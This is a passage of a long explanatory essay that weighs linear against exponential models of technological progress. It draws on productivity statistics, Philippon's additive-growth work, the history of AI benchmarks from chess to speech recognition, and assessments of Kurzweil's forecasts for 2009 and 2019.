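Since the Second World War, productivity in the United States and most other rich countries has followed a straight line more closely than an exponential curve, although the statistical evidence for the line is weaker than it first looks. Over several centuries, the yearly gains have become much larger, so no single line fits. Neither a line nor an exponential curve fits the years from 1999 to 2008 well, because American productivity grew quickly until about 2004 and then at roughly half that pace.

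### Technology as a remainder

Economists calculate total factor productivity (TFP) from a formula that links a country's output $Y$ to its capital $K$ (machines, buildings and so on) and its hours of work $L$:

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is usually about 0.3. $A$ is TFP, and economists calculate its growth by subtraction. If output grows by 3 percent in a year, capital by 3 percent and hours by 1 percent, capital accounts for 0.9 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.7. The remaining 1.4 points are TFP growth.

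TFP is the usual candidate for a single measure of all technology because it covers every industry and weights each improvement by its economic importance. A better seed, a faster chip or a better-run warehouse raises TFP if it yields more output from the same inputs. But TFP is also affected by anything else missing from the formula, such as better-educated workers, busier factories and errors in the data. The economist John Fernald maintains a US series that removes some of these effects by adjusting for education and for how hard firms are running their workers and machines.

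The weighting also explains how computing can improve exponentially with little effect on TFP. TFP growth is roughly the average improvement across industries, weighted by their size. An industry that makes up 2 percent of the economy and improves by 50 percent a year adds one percentage point to TFP growth. If falling prices shrink it to 1 percent of the economy, it adds only half a point, even though its technology is improving as fast as before.

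### The surge and the slowdown

Labour productivity, or output per hour, is easier to measure than TFP because it requires no estimate of capital, but it also rises when workers get more equipment. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026), output per hour in American businesses grew by 3.3 percent a year from 1996 to 2004 and by 1.5 percent a year from 2005 to 2022. Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026) likewise puts growth in the 2010s at about half the rate of the earlier boom. The economic historian Robert Gordon estimated that TFP grew by about 1.0 percent a year from 1994 to 2004 and 0.4 percent a year over the next ten years.

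Based on the San Francisco Fed's growth rates, output per hour rose by about 25 percent between 1999 and 2008, while computing power per dollar grew about 70-fold on Coyle and Hampton's throughput measure. Kurzweil's law implied that the overall rate of progress would nearly double in that time, but productivity growth fell by half. Kurzweil never said that productivity was his measure of progress, but it was the only broad measure available.

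The slowdown was easy to miss in 2008, because a few weak years look much like noise. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* notes that people also recognized the 1990s surge only when it was well under way. Fernald showed in 2014 that the slowdown had begun before the financial crisis, so the crisis could not have started it. The slowdown was concentrated in industries that made information technology or used it heavily, which suggested to him that an exceptional decade had ended and growth had returned to normal. Gordon similarly argued that offices could replace paper with computers and the web only once, and had already done so.

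### Did the statistics miss the digital gains?

Another explanation is that progress continued but the official figures missed it. RAND, a research organization, describes two ways this could happen. If statisticians don't account for what a new smartphone can do that its predecessor couldn't, they overstate inflation and understate output. Search engines and social media are free to users, so most of their value isn't counted in GDP.

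Such errors surely exist, but they can explain a slowdown only if they became larger after 2004. David Byrne, Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf tested this in 2016 by correcting the official figures for computers, communications equipment and software. The corrections raised productivity growth both before and after 2004, but they raised it more before, when the United States made more of its own hardware, so the slowdown became slightly larger. Byrne and colleagues also argued that free digital services mostly improve people's leisure, which is a real benefit but doesn't mean businesses produce more per hour.

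In 2017 Chad Syverson tried four other tests:

- The slowdown occurred in dozens of countries, and its size had no relation to how much information technology a country made or used.
- Without the slowdown, American output in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher. The largest estimate he found of the internet's uncounted value came to less than a third of that.
- If the missing output came from digital industries, they would have had to grow several times as fast as the official figures show.
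- If companies were paying workers to make products they then gave away, national income should exceed national output. It did, but the gap opened before the slowdown and came from profits, not wages.

Later evidence has weakened the second test more than the other three. In a 2019 survey by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the median American wanted about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year. Multiplying that by 250 million adults gives more than all of Syverson's missing output. But GDP also leaves out this kind of value for older inventions, such as running water and antibiotics, which most people would want a lot of money to give up. Counting it only for search engines would make recent progress look too fast. The other three tests don't depend on such surveys, and together with the work of Byrne and colleagues they make it unlikely that mismeasurement explains most of the slowdown.

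### Philippon's straight line

Most models of economic growth assume that TFP grows exponentially, so economists treat a falling percentage rate as a puzzle. The economist Thomas Philippon argued that they had chosen the wrong curve. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, compared an exponential model of TFP with a linear one:

$$A_{t+\tau} = A_t\,e^{g\tau} \qquad\text{or}\qquad A_{t+\tau} = A_t + b\tau$$

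Here $\tau$ is the number of years ahead, $g$ the growth rate and $b$ the yearly gain. Philippon found that American TFP, set at 1 in 1947, has risen by about 0.0245 a year since. As with any linear growth, the percentage growth rate falls over time.

| Year | TFP on Philippon's line | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.00 | 2.5% |
| 1988 | 2.00 | 1.2% |
| 1999 | 2.27 | 1.1% |
| 2008 | 2.49 | 1.0% |
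| 2026 | 2.94 | 0.8% |

In his simplest test, two imaginary forecasters in 1983 know American TFP only since 1947. One projects it to 2019 with a straight line and the other with an exponential curve. Both fit the data up to 1983 about equally well, but the line comes close to actual TFP after that, while the exponential ends up far too high.

Philippon then repeated the exercise for every year in the data, each time estimating the trend only from earlier years. He used TFP estimates for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, compiled by Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat. The table gives typical forecast errors, as a percentage of average TFP, from the revised version of *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023).

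| Data | Years ahead | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1947–2019 | 10 | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| United States, 1947–2019 | 20 | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| United States, 1890–2019 | 10 | 8.6% | 10.7% |
| United States, 1890–2019 | 20 | 14.5% | 20.9% |
| Average of 23 countries, 1950–2019 | 10 | 10.2% | 16.2% |

To check whether the linear model's better forecasts could be due to luck, Philippon simulated 5,000 histories of 73 years in which growth was exponential. The linear model forecast slightly better in about a quarter of them, which shows how hard the two models are to tell apart. But its advantage was as large as in the real American data in only 2 percent of the histories, or 4 percent of those that happened to include a slowdown.

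The linear model also helps identify real slowdowns. By that standard, the United States did not slow down, because its yearly gain was slightly larger after 1990 than before. The yearly gain fell by more than half in the euro area and by almost 60 percent in Japan.

A linear trend doesn't explain the change around 2004, however. If TFP follows the line and businesses add capital at a matching pace, output per hour should have grown by about 1.5 percent in 1999 and 1.4 percent in 2008. Actual growth in output per hour at American businesses fell from more than 3 percent to about 1.5 percent. On this account, the surge was a temporary departure from the line, much as Fernald thought.

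The decade from 1999 to 2008 could not have settled which model is right either. Philippon estimates that it takes about ten years to distinguish exponential from linear growth if TFP grows at 2 percent a year, assuming measurement noise of 1 percent and a known trend. The same formula gives 20 years for growth of 1 percent a year, which was roughly the trend by 1999.

Whether productivity grows linearly also depends on how it is defined. In Philippon's formula, technology is measured by TFP, which multiplies everything the economy produces. Some economists use a version in which technology multiplies only labour. This second measure equals TFP raised to a power of about 1.4, so the two can't both follow a straight line, just as the side and area of a growing square can't. In the long run, output per hour grows in proportion to the second measure, so a tripling of TFP would raise output per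 hour almost fivefold. Living standards can therefore rise by more each year even if TFP grows linearly.

### How much better does the line fit?

A forecast error shows which model did better but not how strongly the data favour it. Statisticians measure that strength with the ratio of the two models' likelihoods. A ratio of 50 means someone who thought the two models equally likely before seeing the data should now put the odds at 50 to 1.

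For American TFP since 1954, the simplest versions of the two models give a ratio of about 50 in favour of the linear model. Most of this comes from their assumptions about noise rather than the trend. The exponential model assumes random shocks of a constant percentage size, while the linear model assumes shocks of a constant size in points. American growth has become steadier in percentage terms, which counts against the exponential model even if its trend is correct. If both models allow the shocks to shrink over time, the ratio falls to about 1.6, and the undecided person should be only 61 percent confident in the linear model.

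Philippon had counted the steadier growth as a success for his model, because economists had struggled to explain it. That is reasonable when comparing how well complete models describe the data. But the dispute over technology is about the trend, and a change in the size of recessions is weak evidence about that.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, answered several of these points with data up to 2022. They scored each model by the probability it had given, ten years in advance, to the TFP that occurred. The linear model's weight started at only 10 percent and rose to almost 100 percent. The result was the same when they let the size of the shocks change three times, and when they allowed the exponential model more changes of trend than the linear one. The linear model also did better in all but one of the 23 countries. The exception is Ireland according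 to the paper's text, but Greece according to its table of forecast errors.

This is stronger evidence than the original paper had, but "almost 100 percent" is too confident. Two ten-year forecasts made a year apart share nine of their ten years, so adding up the scores counts much of the evidence repeatedly. Jones and colleagues reduce the weight of the scores by three-quarters, mainly to allow for unusual shocks, but this may not be enough. In the 2023 version, the data were decisive at every forecast horizon except one year, where forecasts don't overlap.

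They also compared the models with professional forecasts made since 1992 and found that the forecasts looked linear. This is weak evidence about the shape of the curve, because at 1 percent growth a year, a line and an exponential differ by less than half a percent after ten years. The match mostly shows that forecasters lowered their estimates as growth slowed.

More importantly, the choice between linear and exponential growth leaves out the patterns in between. TFP might grow with the square of time, for example, or exponentially at a rate that slowly declines. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reject models that curve upward less strongly than an exponential, but they can reject with some confidence a constant percentage growth rate since the war.

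### Three jumps since 1650

A single straight line fits longer periods badly. If TFP had always risen by the same amount each year as it did after the war, it would have been zero in the early twentieth century. Philippon therefore divided history into periods of linear growth, with breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In the next table, the yearly gains are percentages of the 1930 level, and the growth rates are derived from them.

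| Period | Yearly gain | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.1 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.5 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1930–2020 | 4.2 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

Philippon connects the later breaks with technologies that changed many industries at once. For example, electricity and the internal combustion engine came into large-scale use in the 1930s, decades after their invention. The break of 1650 is harder to explain because it comes before the Industrial Revolution. He suggests that people may have worked longer hours, which his early data can't show.

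These early data are crude. For the years before 1930, he used British GDP per person, raised to the power of two-thirds, as a stand-in for TFP, and he called the assumptions behind this "heroic". He switched to American data in 1930, the year of the largest break. The yearly gain rises ninefold in the spliced series but about three and a half times in American data alone, so the switch exaggerates the jump.

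The breaks also make the linear model very flexible. Four segments, each with its own slope and noise level, need eleven parameters, while a plain exponential needs two. If an exponential gets the same number of breaks at the same dates, it fits the British series much better than the linear model does. The likelihood ratio is in the thousands, although with so many parameters it is hard to be sure of having found the best fit for either model. Even in simulations of 133 years of steady but noisy exponential growth, two straight segments consistently fit better than the exponential that generated the data.

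Philippon's long-run model combines linear and exponential growth. Each year there is a small chance, at most 1 percent, of a technological revolution that sets a new yearly gain in proportion to the level of TFP at the time. Growth is linear between revolutions, but each revolution builds on all earlier progress, as in an exponential model. The disagreement with Kurzweil therefore depends partly on the time span, because yearly gains rose about 40-fold over three centuries but stayed roughly constant over the last 90 years. Computers have not yet produced a new break in the size of the yearly gains.

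### More researchers for the same growth

TFP is a measure of results. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb asked in 2020 how much research it took to achieve them. They divided the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. (Huebner had divided innovations by the whole population, which is a much rougher measure of effort.)

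"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) reports that research effort in the United States had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but total factor productivity (TFP) was growing more slowly, so TFP growth per researcher had fallen about 41-fold. The country would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep the economy growing at a constant percentage rate. The paper reports the same pattern in particular fields. For example, keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

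This result assumes that a constant *percentage* rate is the natural standard. If ideas add to productivity instead of multiplying it, a falling percentage rate is normal, and some of the decline disappears. Philippon makes this point, and also warns that official figures for research spending cover only part of innovation and are mostly missing before the war. But even if the yearly gain in points has been constant since the 1930s, the gain per researcher has fallen 23-fold, because research effort rose 23-fold. Jones and colleagues agree that linear growth does not explain this fall.

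A standard equation in growth theory makes the problem clearer. Let $R$ be the number of researchers and $\varphi$ the effect of existing technology on new discoveries:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{\varphi}R$$

With a constant number of researchers, $\varphi = 1$ gives the exponential growth of Kurzweil's simple model. Philippon concludes that $\varphi$ is about 0, meaning that past advances neither help nor hinder new ones, but that also requires a constant number of researchers. For yearly gains to stay the same while TFP rose to almost five times its 1930 level and research effort rose 23-fold, $\varphi$ would have to be about −2. That would mean new ideas became much harder to find as technology advanced. Old tools may still help create new ones, as Kurzweil argues, but on these figures something else has more than cancelled that effect.

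François Chollet, an AI researcher, made a related argument about science in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). The number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, and their computers improved even faster, yet he thought understanding had advanced only linearly. He did not think physics had improved more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. He argued that this was because each major discovery multiplies the effort needed for the next. If every discovery takes twice as much effort as the last, and total effort doubles every 15 years, discoveries arrive at a constant pace.

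He supported this with a simulation of a field with 100 possible discoveries, each of which has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another with 100 units of effort each, and pick the most valuable discoveries still available. On average, the first researcher achieved an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

Chollet's running total rises from 801 to 1,111 to 1,357, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of researchers, which is not the exponential decline he described. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, its square root does too, though more slowly. His simulated field would therefore make exponential rather than linear progress until it began to run out of discoveries. His verbal argument holds only if each discovery multiplies the effort needed for the next, which the simulation doesn't establish.

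He admitted that he had no data and told readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog". In a note added later, he said that a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen supplied the evidence. They had asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades, and found little sign that newer ones were more important, despite the huge growth in research. This supports the view that science has diminishing returns, but it can't show that progress is linear, because comparing pairs only produces a ranking.

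### Productivity up to 2026

American labour productivity growth has picked up again. Output per hour outside farming has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019, according to official figures reported in the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 3.6 percent in the headline is a single quarter's growth expressed as a yearly rate, and the increase over the previous twelve months was 2.1 percent.

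TFP growth looks much weaker. The quarterly figures in the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* imply that TFP grew by about 1.1 percent in the year to mid-2026, but fell by about 0.4 percent after adjustment for how hard firms were using their workers and machines. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* puts adjusted growth at 0.07 percent for the four quarters ending in March 2026. Technology did not get worse in early 2026, so these numbers mostly show that a remainder like TFP is unreliable over short periods.

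The gap between the two measures does not rule out a real boom, because labour productivity also began to speed up before TFP in the mid-1990s (Fortune, 2026). But there is little evidence yet that AI is responsible for the recent pickup. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff found that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far and that most of the pickup began before the current AI tools, though they expect large effects eventually (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026).

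In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) separates what AI adds to spending from what it adds to productivity. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because the country imports most of the equipment. Including the rise in share prices brought the effect to about 0.6 percent. Both effects come from higher demand, which can raise GDP without any improvement in technology. Furman believes that AI has begun to raise productivity as well, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

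If Philippon's linear trend still held, output per hour would now be growing by about 1.2 percent a year, a percentage point less than the official average since 2019. The comparison is rough because his data also cover government and households. A lasting gap of that size would suggest a fourth break in the trend, like the one around 1930. But the gap may not last, since the larger surge that began in 1996 ended after nine years.

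## Did the abilities of computers keep pace with their hardware up to 2009?

In most fields with a usable record, computers' abilities improved at a roughly constant or slowing rate, while their hardware improved exponentially. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year, and the largest number anyone had factored grew by five or six digits a year. Error rates in transcribing telephone conversations fell quickly in the late 1990s and slowly after 2000. The main exception was software for planning problems, which roughly doubled in speed every year even on unchanged hardware.

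### Chess and Go

Chess has the longest record. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Katja Grace (2013) collected several rating lists for chess programs. The year-end leaders on the Swedish list gained about 50 Elo points a year from 1985 to 2007, and an older chart shows about 40 a year from 1960. The ratings rose linearly, while the odds of beating a fixed opponent doubled every 2.4 years. The gain from 1999 to 2008 comes to 450 points, which gives the best program of 2008 odds of about 13 to 1 of beating the best program of 1999.

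Chess ratings can measure progress beyond the human level because programs can play each other. In an earlier book, Kurzweil had predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. Programs' ratings had risen fairly smoothly since the 1960s and kept rising at about the same pace after the match, although the win seemed sudden to the public.

The share of the gain that came from hardware is much harder to estimate. One estimate from the 1970s and 1980s implies that doubling a computer's speed adds 77 points, while Grace's analysis of a hardware change on the Swedish list in 2008 gives only 0 to 30. If speed doubles every two years, hardware would account for anywhere from none to more than three-quarters of the 50 points gained each year. Grace settled on about half, which is reasonable but far from precise.

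Software progress was also less regular than the long trend suggests. On a list that kept the hardware constant, the best program of 2013 was about 250 points stronger than the best of 2006, and most of that gain came in one jump in 2008, with a new version of the program Rybka. The lists are not perfectly stable either. In early 2012, one of them cut the ratings of all its top programs by around 200 points, equal to four years of normal progress, apparently because its managers had changed their method.

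Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades (a stone is the unit of handicap that a stronger player gives a weaker one), but the progress was uneven. In one series of matches against young human players, the handicap that programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and at another point it stopped falling for three years.

### Speech recognition

Researchers score speech recognition by word error rate. If a program substitutes $S$ words, drops $D$ and inserts $I$ in a passage of $N$ words, its error rate is

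$$\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

NIST, the US standards institute, ran regular tests with this measure from the late 1980s. The first tests used prepared sentences read aloud, and later ones used news broadcasts and conversation. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) shows the results as short falling lines, each starting at a high error rate because researchers had moved to a harder task.

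Progress within a task could be fast. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1998) reported in *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* that the lowest error rate for news broadcasts fell from 16.2 percent to 13.5 percent in one year. At that pace, errors would halve in less than four years. They also tested programs limited to a processing time of ten times the recording's length. The best of these had an error rate of 16.1 percent, about the same as the previous year's lowest rate, so a year of progress had roughly offset the limit on computing time.

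Conversation was harder for computers to recognize. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) lists four milestones for telephone calls between strangers. The table adds the average yearly improvement between milestones.

| Year | Word error rate | Yearly fall in points | Yearly fall in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 43% | | |
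| 2000 | 19.3% | 4.7 | 15% |
| 2004 | 15.2% | 1.0 | 6% |
| 2015 | 8.0% | 0.7 | 6% |

The results come from different sets of recordings, so small differences mean little, but progress clearly slowed after 2000 in both percentage points and relative terms. Computing power per dollar was still growing quickly then. The best program of 2004 made several times as many errors as people, whose error rate IARPA's *Babel Overview* (2011) puts at 2 to 4 percent.

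NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* shows that the institute last tested transcription of telephone conversations in October 2004 and then tested only meetings, where several people talk in one room. A reader in 2008 would therefore have seen a slowdown in the official results for telephone conversations, followed by four years without new ones.

For error rates, a linear forecast is more optimistic than an exponential one. If errors had kept falling by the same number of percentage points a year as in 2000–2004, they would have reached 4 percent, Saon's estimate for people, around 2015. If they had kept falling by the same proportion each year, they would have reached it in about 2026. For 2016, the linear forecast gives 2.9 percent and the exponential one 7.4 percent. The actual result fell between the two. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported that a Microsoft system had slightly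 beaten professional transcribers, who had an error rate of 5.9 percent.

That test was easier than it sounds. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) points out that 36 of its 40 speakers also appear in the training recordings. But the improvement was real and came largely from neural networks, which began replacing the older statistical models in about 2010. In 2012, shortly before Xiong's result, the speech researcher Roger Moore thought that errors in conversational speech were approaching a floor of 20 to 50 percent. His view is a little odd, since IBM had already reached 15.2 percent in 2004, but many people shared the impression of a plateau.

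Training data also had diminishing returns. In two studies of news broadcasts that Grace cites, speech recognition errors fell by a constant amount each time the quantity of recordings grew by the same factor. If that trend had continued, eliminating errors would have required between 600,000 and 10 million hours of speech, while IBM's 2015 system used about 2,000. Exponential growth in the supply of recordings would therefore have improved accuracy linearly.

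### Three driving contests

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held contests for driverless vehicles in 2004, 2005 and 2007. In March 2004, 15 vehicles set out on a 142-mile desert course, and the one that got farthest was stuck after 7.4 miles. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a similar 132-mile course. The winner, from Stanford, took just under seven hours.

The longest distance grew 18-fold in 19 months, and the true improvement may have been larger, because the winner might have gone farther on a longer course. Computing power per dollar grew perhaps two- or threefold in that time, so most of the gain must have come from better software, better sensors and more practice.

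The 2007 contest took place on a disused air base laid out as a town, where vehicles had to obey traffic laws and deal with other cars. Six of the 11 finalists completed the 60 miles. The winner averaged about 14 miles an hour, compared with 19 in the desert, and the distance fell by a larger proportion. Neither drop means the vehicles had got worse, because driving in traffic is a different and harder task. The contests are good evidence of rapid progress, but they can't show whether it was linear or exponential, because the desert course had become too easy after two attempts and the town course was used only once.

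### Planning, logic and factoring

Mixed integer programming is a method for finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft to assign to a route. A test on 1,852 practical problems compared versions of the commercial program CPLEX released between 1991 and 2007. The testers apparently ran every version on the same hardware. Grace concludes that speed roughly doubled each year, which would mean a 512-fold gain from 1999 to 2008. Computing power per dollar grew less than that over the same years on every measure used earlier.

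It is probably an optimistic example. Grace notes that this field attracted attention because its programs had improved so much. The test also used modern problems, which may favour newer versions because programmers had designed them with such problems in mind. In the related field of linear programming, according to one account, algorithms brought a 3,300-fold speedup and hardware a 1,600-fold speedup in the years before 2004, but algorithms made little further progress up to 2011.

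Logic solvers improved more slowly. They work on satisfiability (SAT) problems, which ask whether any combination of true and false values can make a long formula true. Chip designers use them to look for errors in circuits. Grace compared the best times on the same practical and handmade problems in the competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011, and found that solving times fell by about 19 percent a year. On random problems they fell by 12 or 29 percent, depending on which part of the range she measured. (Her summary gives a range of 5 to 15 percent, which is lower than most of her own overall figures.)

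Those competitions cover only four years, but Grace found indirect evidence about the shape of the curve. Problems that originally took more than 100 seconds were solved 24 percent faster each year, while those that took less than a second were solved 9 percent faster. Progress on any one problem may therefore slow as it becomes easier, even if the field as a whole keeps advancing.

Individual SAT problems are also poor measures of long-run progress. In 1994, testers gave up on one problem after more than 3,000 seconds. Its solving time soon became too short to measure accurately, falling to a hundredth of a second by 2001. Another problem was not solved by any solver tried between 1994 and 2008, so it gave no solving times to compare.

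Fast progress can look slow when it is measured by the size of the problems computers can solve. Suppose a solver needs time proportional to $2^n$ for a problem with $n$ variables, as can happen with the hardest SAT problems. Each doubling of speed then adds only one variable to the largest problem it can solve in a fixed time. If speed grows exponentially, that size grows linearly, as chess ratings do. Practical problems often have structure that solvers can exploit. By the mid-2000s, solvers could handle some industrial formulas with more than a million variables, but they could still fail on random formulas with several hundred.

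The largest number that researchers had factored into primes grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits by the time of Grace's survey, or about 5.5 digits a year. This growth was roughly linear in digits, although the number itself grew about 300,000-fold a year. These records don't show what a fixed budget could achieve, because the computing work used to set them had risen about 10,000-fold since 1990.

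### Better hardware or better algorithms?

Grace's overall estimate is that better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. The table shows how this varied.

| Field | Pace | Part due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 50 Elo points a year | About half |
| Go | One stone a year | About half |
| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
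| Mixed integer programming | Speed doubled every year | All, on fixed hardware |
| SAT solving | About 19% less time each year | Nearly all |
| Factoring | 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |

If hardware speed doubles every two years and algorithms contribute half as much improvement as hardware, the combined speed doubles every 16 months. If algorithms contribute as much as hardware, it doubles every 12 months. Computers' speed at these tasks was therefore growing faster than the speed of their chips.

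The estimate probably overstates progress in software generally. Supporters of more funding for large simulations compiled the physics examples, and Grace warns that easily measured qualities may improve faster than others. For instance, a speech program's accuracy on a standard test is a poor measure of how many everyday situations it can handle.

No one can completely separate the effects of hardware from those of algorithms, either. In 2012 a team led by Geoffrey Hinton cut the error rate in a large image recognition contest to about 15 percent, when other teams were at about 25 percent. Yann LeCun, who had developed the type of neural network they used, told one of Grace's colleagues that the method was old. It performed this well only once faster hardware, in this case graphics chips, let the team train it on a large set of images in about a week.

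Grace's survey described machine learning as making "steeply diminishing progress" in percentage accuracy, with some recent exceptions in vision. AI Impacts later added a note that nobody had updated the findings since 2013 and that machine learning had since progressed faster. Progress did slow before 2009 on the tests of the time, but that slowdown poorly predicted the next ten years.

### Scoring 172 claims about 2009

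Forecasts for a specific year offer another test, because they cover abilities that no benchmark measured. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described the world of 2009 in detail. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, split the description into 172 statements and recruited volunteers to judge them.

Nine of the eighteen people who offered to help assessed the statements. Each worked through the list in a different random order, according to *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's account of the method. One judged all 172 statements and another only ten, and together the volunteers made 531 assessments on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong counted claims that came true by 2011. He told the volunteers not to give ambiguous claims the benefit of the doubt or mark claims down for being obvious. A claim had to be clear enough that a reader in 1999 could have profited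 from believing it.

Armstrong reported in 2013 that the volunteers rated 42 percent of the claims true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. Averaging by volunteer instead of by assessment made almost no difference. A separate group on the website Youtopia rated 30 percent true and 57 percent false. Members of that group chose which claims to judge, so their result is less reliable, but the gap shows how much the score depends on the judges. Alex Knapp, who reviewed the claims for Forbes, also found most of them wrong, according to The New Atlantis.

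In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) scored himself much higher. Of the 147 predictions he counted in the book, he rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and three wrong. Earlier that year he had counted only 108 predictions and claimed 102 as successes. The table also includes the later scoring of his predictions for 2019.

| Scored by | Claims | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
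|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia group | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers, for 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Even the number of claims depends on who counts them. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong treated this as two claims, so Kurzweil got the first wrong and the second right, although few people in 1999 would have found the second one informative.

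### Vague claims and late ones

Kurzweil's higher score comes partly from reading his predictions generously. He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboards, and he marked this correct by counting music players and cameras as computers. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. To get near a dozen, he counted the printer on a desk and expected the extra cores inside each processor to make up the rest.

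In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, the science journalist John Rennie argued that such readings made the claims almost impossible to refute. In 2005, for example, Kurzweil had said that computers would "disappear" by 2010. If that only meant people would carry smartphones and other small devices, it was already happening when he said it. Rennie also thought Kurzweil's clearest successes were often unoriginal. In his 1990 book, Kurzweil predicted a society that did its everyday business online, but the French were already using almost three million terminals for such things in 1987.

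Kurzweil objected that critics picked out a few failures and ignored the rest. The objection was fair against a reviewer who listed seven errors, but it doesn't apply to Armstrong's volunteers, who assessed the claims in random order.

His other defence was that a forecast only a few years late is still essentially right. If a computer passed the Turing test in 2033 instead of 2029, he wrote, his vision of the future would have been correct and the sceptics' wrong. This is reasonable if the question is whether machines will ever pass the test, but much weaker if it is how fast technology progresses, because the forecast is then mainly about the date.

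Even some of his hardware forecasts were too optimistic. He expected a top supercomputer to perform 20 quadrillion calculations a second by 2009. By his own account, the fastest machine in the world at the end of 2010 was about an eighth as fast. Closing that gap would take three doublings, or a little over three years at the pace supercomputers had been improving.

### What the scores can say about the rate of progress

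The score of 42 percent measures the accuracy of Kurzweil's forecasts, not the rate of technological growth. It can't show that an exponential view of technology works better than a linear one, because nobody scored a list of forecasts from someone who expected linear progress in 1999. Such a person would also have predicted lighter laptops and more online shopping. The score does suggest that Kurzweil was a decent forecaster, since many of his claims were specific and could easily have been wrong.

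A prediction can miss its date for several reasons. Kurzweil expected people to dictate most of their text by 2009. Speech recognition was not good enough then, but it is now, and most people still type, so he was wrong partly about software and partly about what people like to do. Adoption can also change without new technology. He expected most teaching and most meetings to be remote in 2019, which was false that year but arguably true for some months in 2020 because of the pandemic.

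Forecasts can also be too cautious. In 1976 Raj Reddy predicted that a system that could recognize connected speech would be possible within ten years for $20,000. It took longer, but Huang and colleagues point out that the eventual systems cost far less, and that phones later offered better ones for free. A scorer who looked only at the date would mark the prediction wrong and miss that its price forecast was too cautious.

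Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 scored clearly worse than those for 2009. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that the volunteers rated 52 percent of the claims plainly false. But many of the claims were not independent. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five, all of which they rated false, and most of them concerned virtual reality convincing enough to replace another person's presence or touch. One wrong guess about a technology therefore produced several errors, so the number of failures overstates the evidence against Kurzweil.

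Delays would be more informative than hit rates. If the claims for 2009 typically came true in 2019, the changes took twenty years instead of the ten Kurzweil allowed. That is half the pace he expected, but it would not rule out exponential growth, because an exponential with twice the doubling time takes twice as long to reach any given level. To tell the curves apart, someone would have to record when each claim came true and check whether the delays grew with the length of the forecast. Scoring the same list again in 2029 would not help, because most of the claims stay true once they become true, so the score can hardly fall.

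AI has since fulfilled several of the late predictions. Around 2020, one reader of Armstrong's results noted that accurate transcription, glasses that caption speech and translation apps for ordinary conversation had arrived only in the previous few years. The same reader thought Kurzweil had been too optimistic about hardware and biology and better on software, the reverse of the usual complaint about him. Large neural networks are also in wide use, as he expected for 2019, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, though on ordinary roads rather than the intelligent highways he described.

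## Do measures of current AI systems show steady or accelerating progress?

Most measures of current AI systems show that progress sped up in late 2024, when companies introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Several measures also show a second speed-up in 2026, but that evidence covers less than a year. The apparent pace of progress depends on the metric as much as it did for Kurzweil and Tuomi. From late 2024 to late 2025, the best models' results rose in a nearly straight line on one index, grew exponentially on a second measure and barely changed on a third.

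### Why test scores follow S-curves

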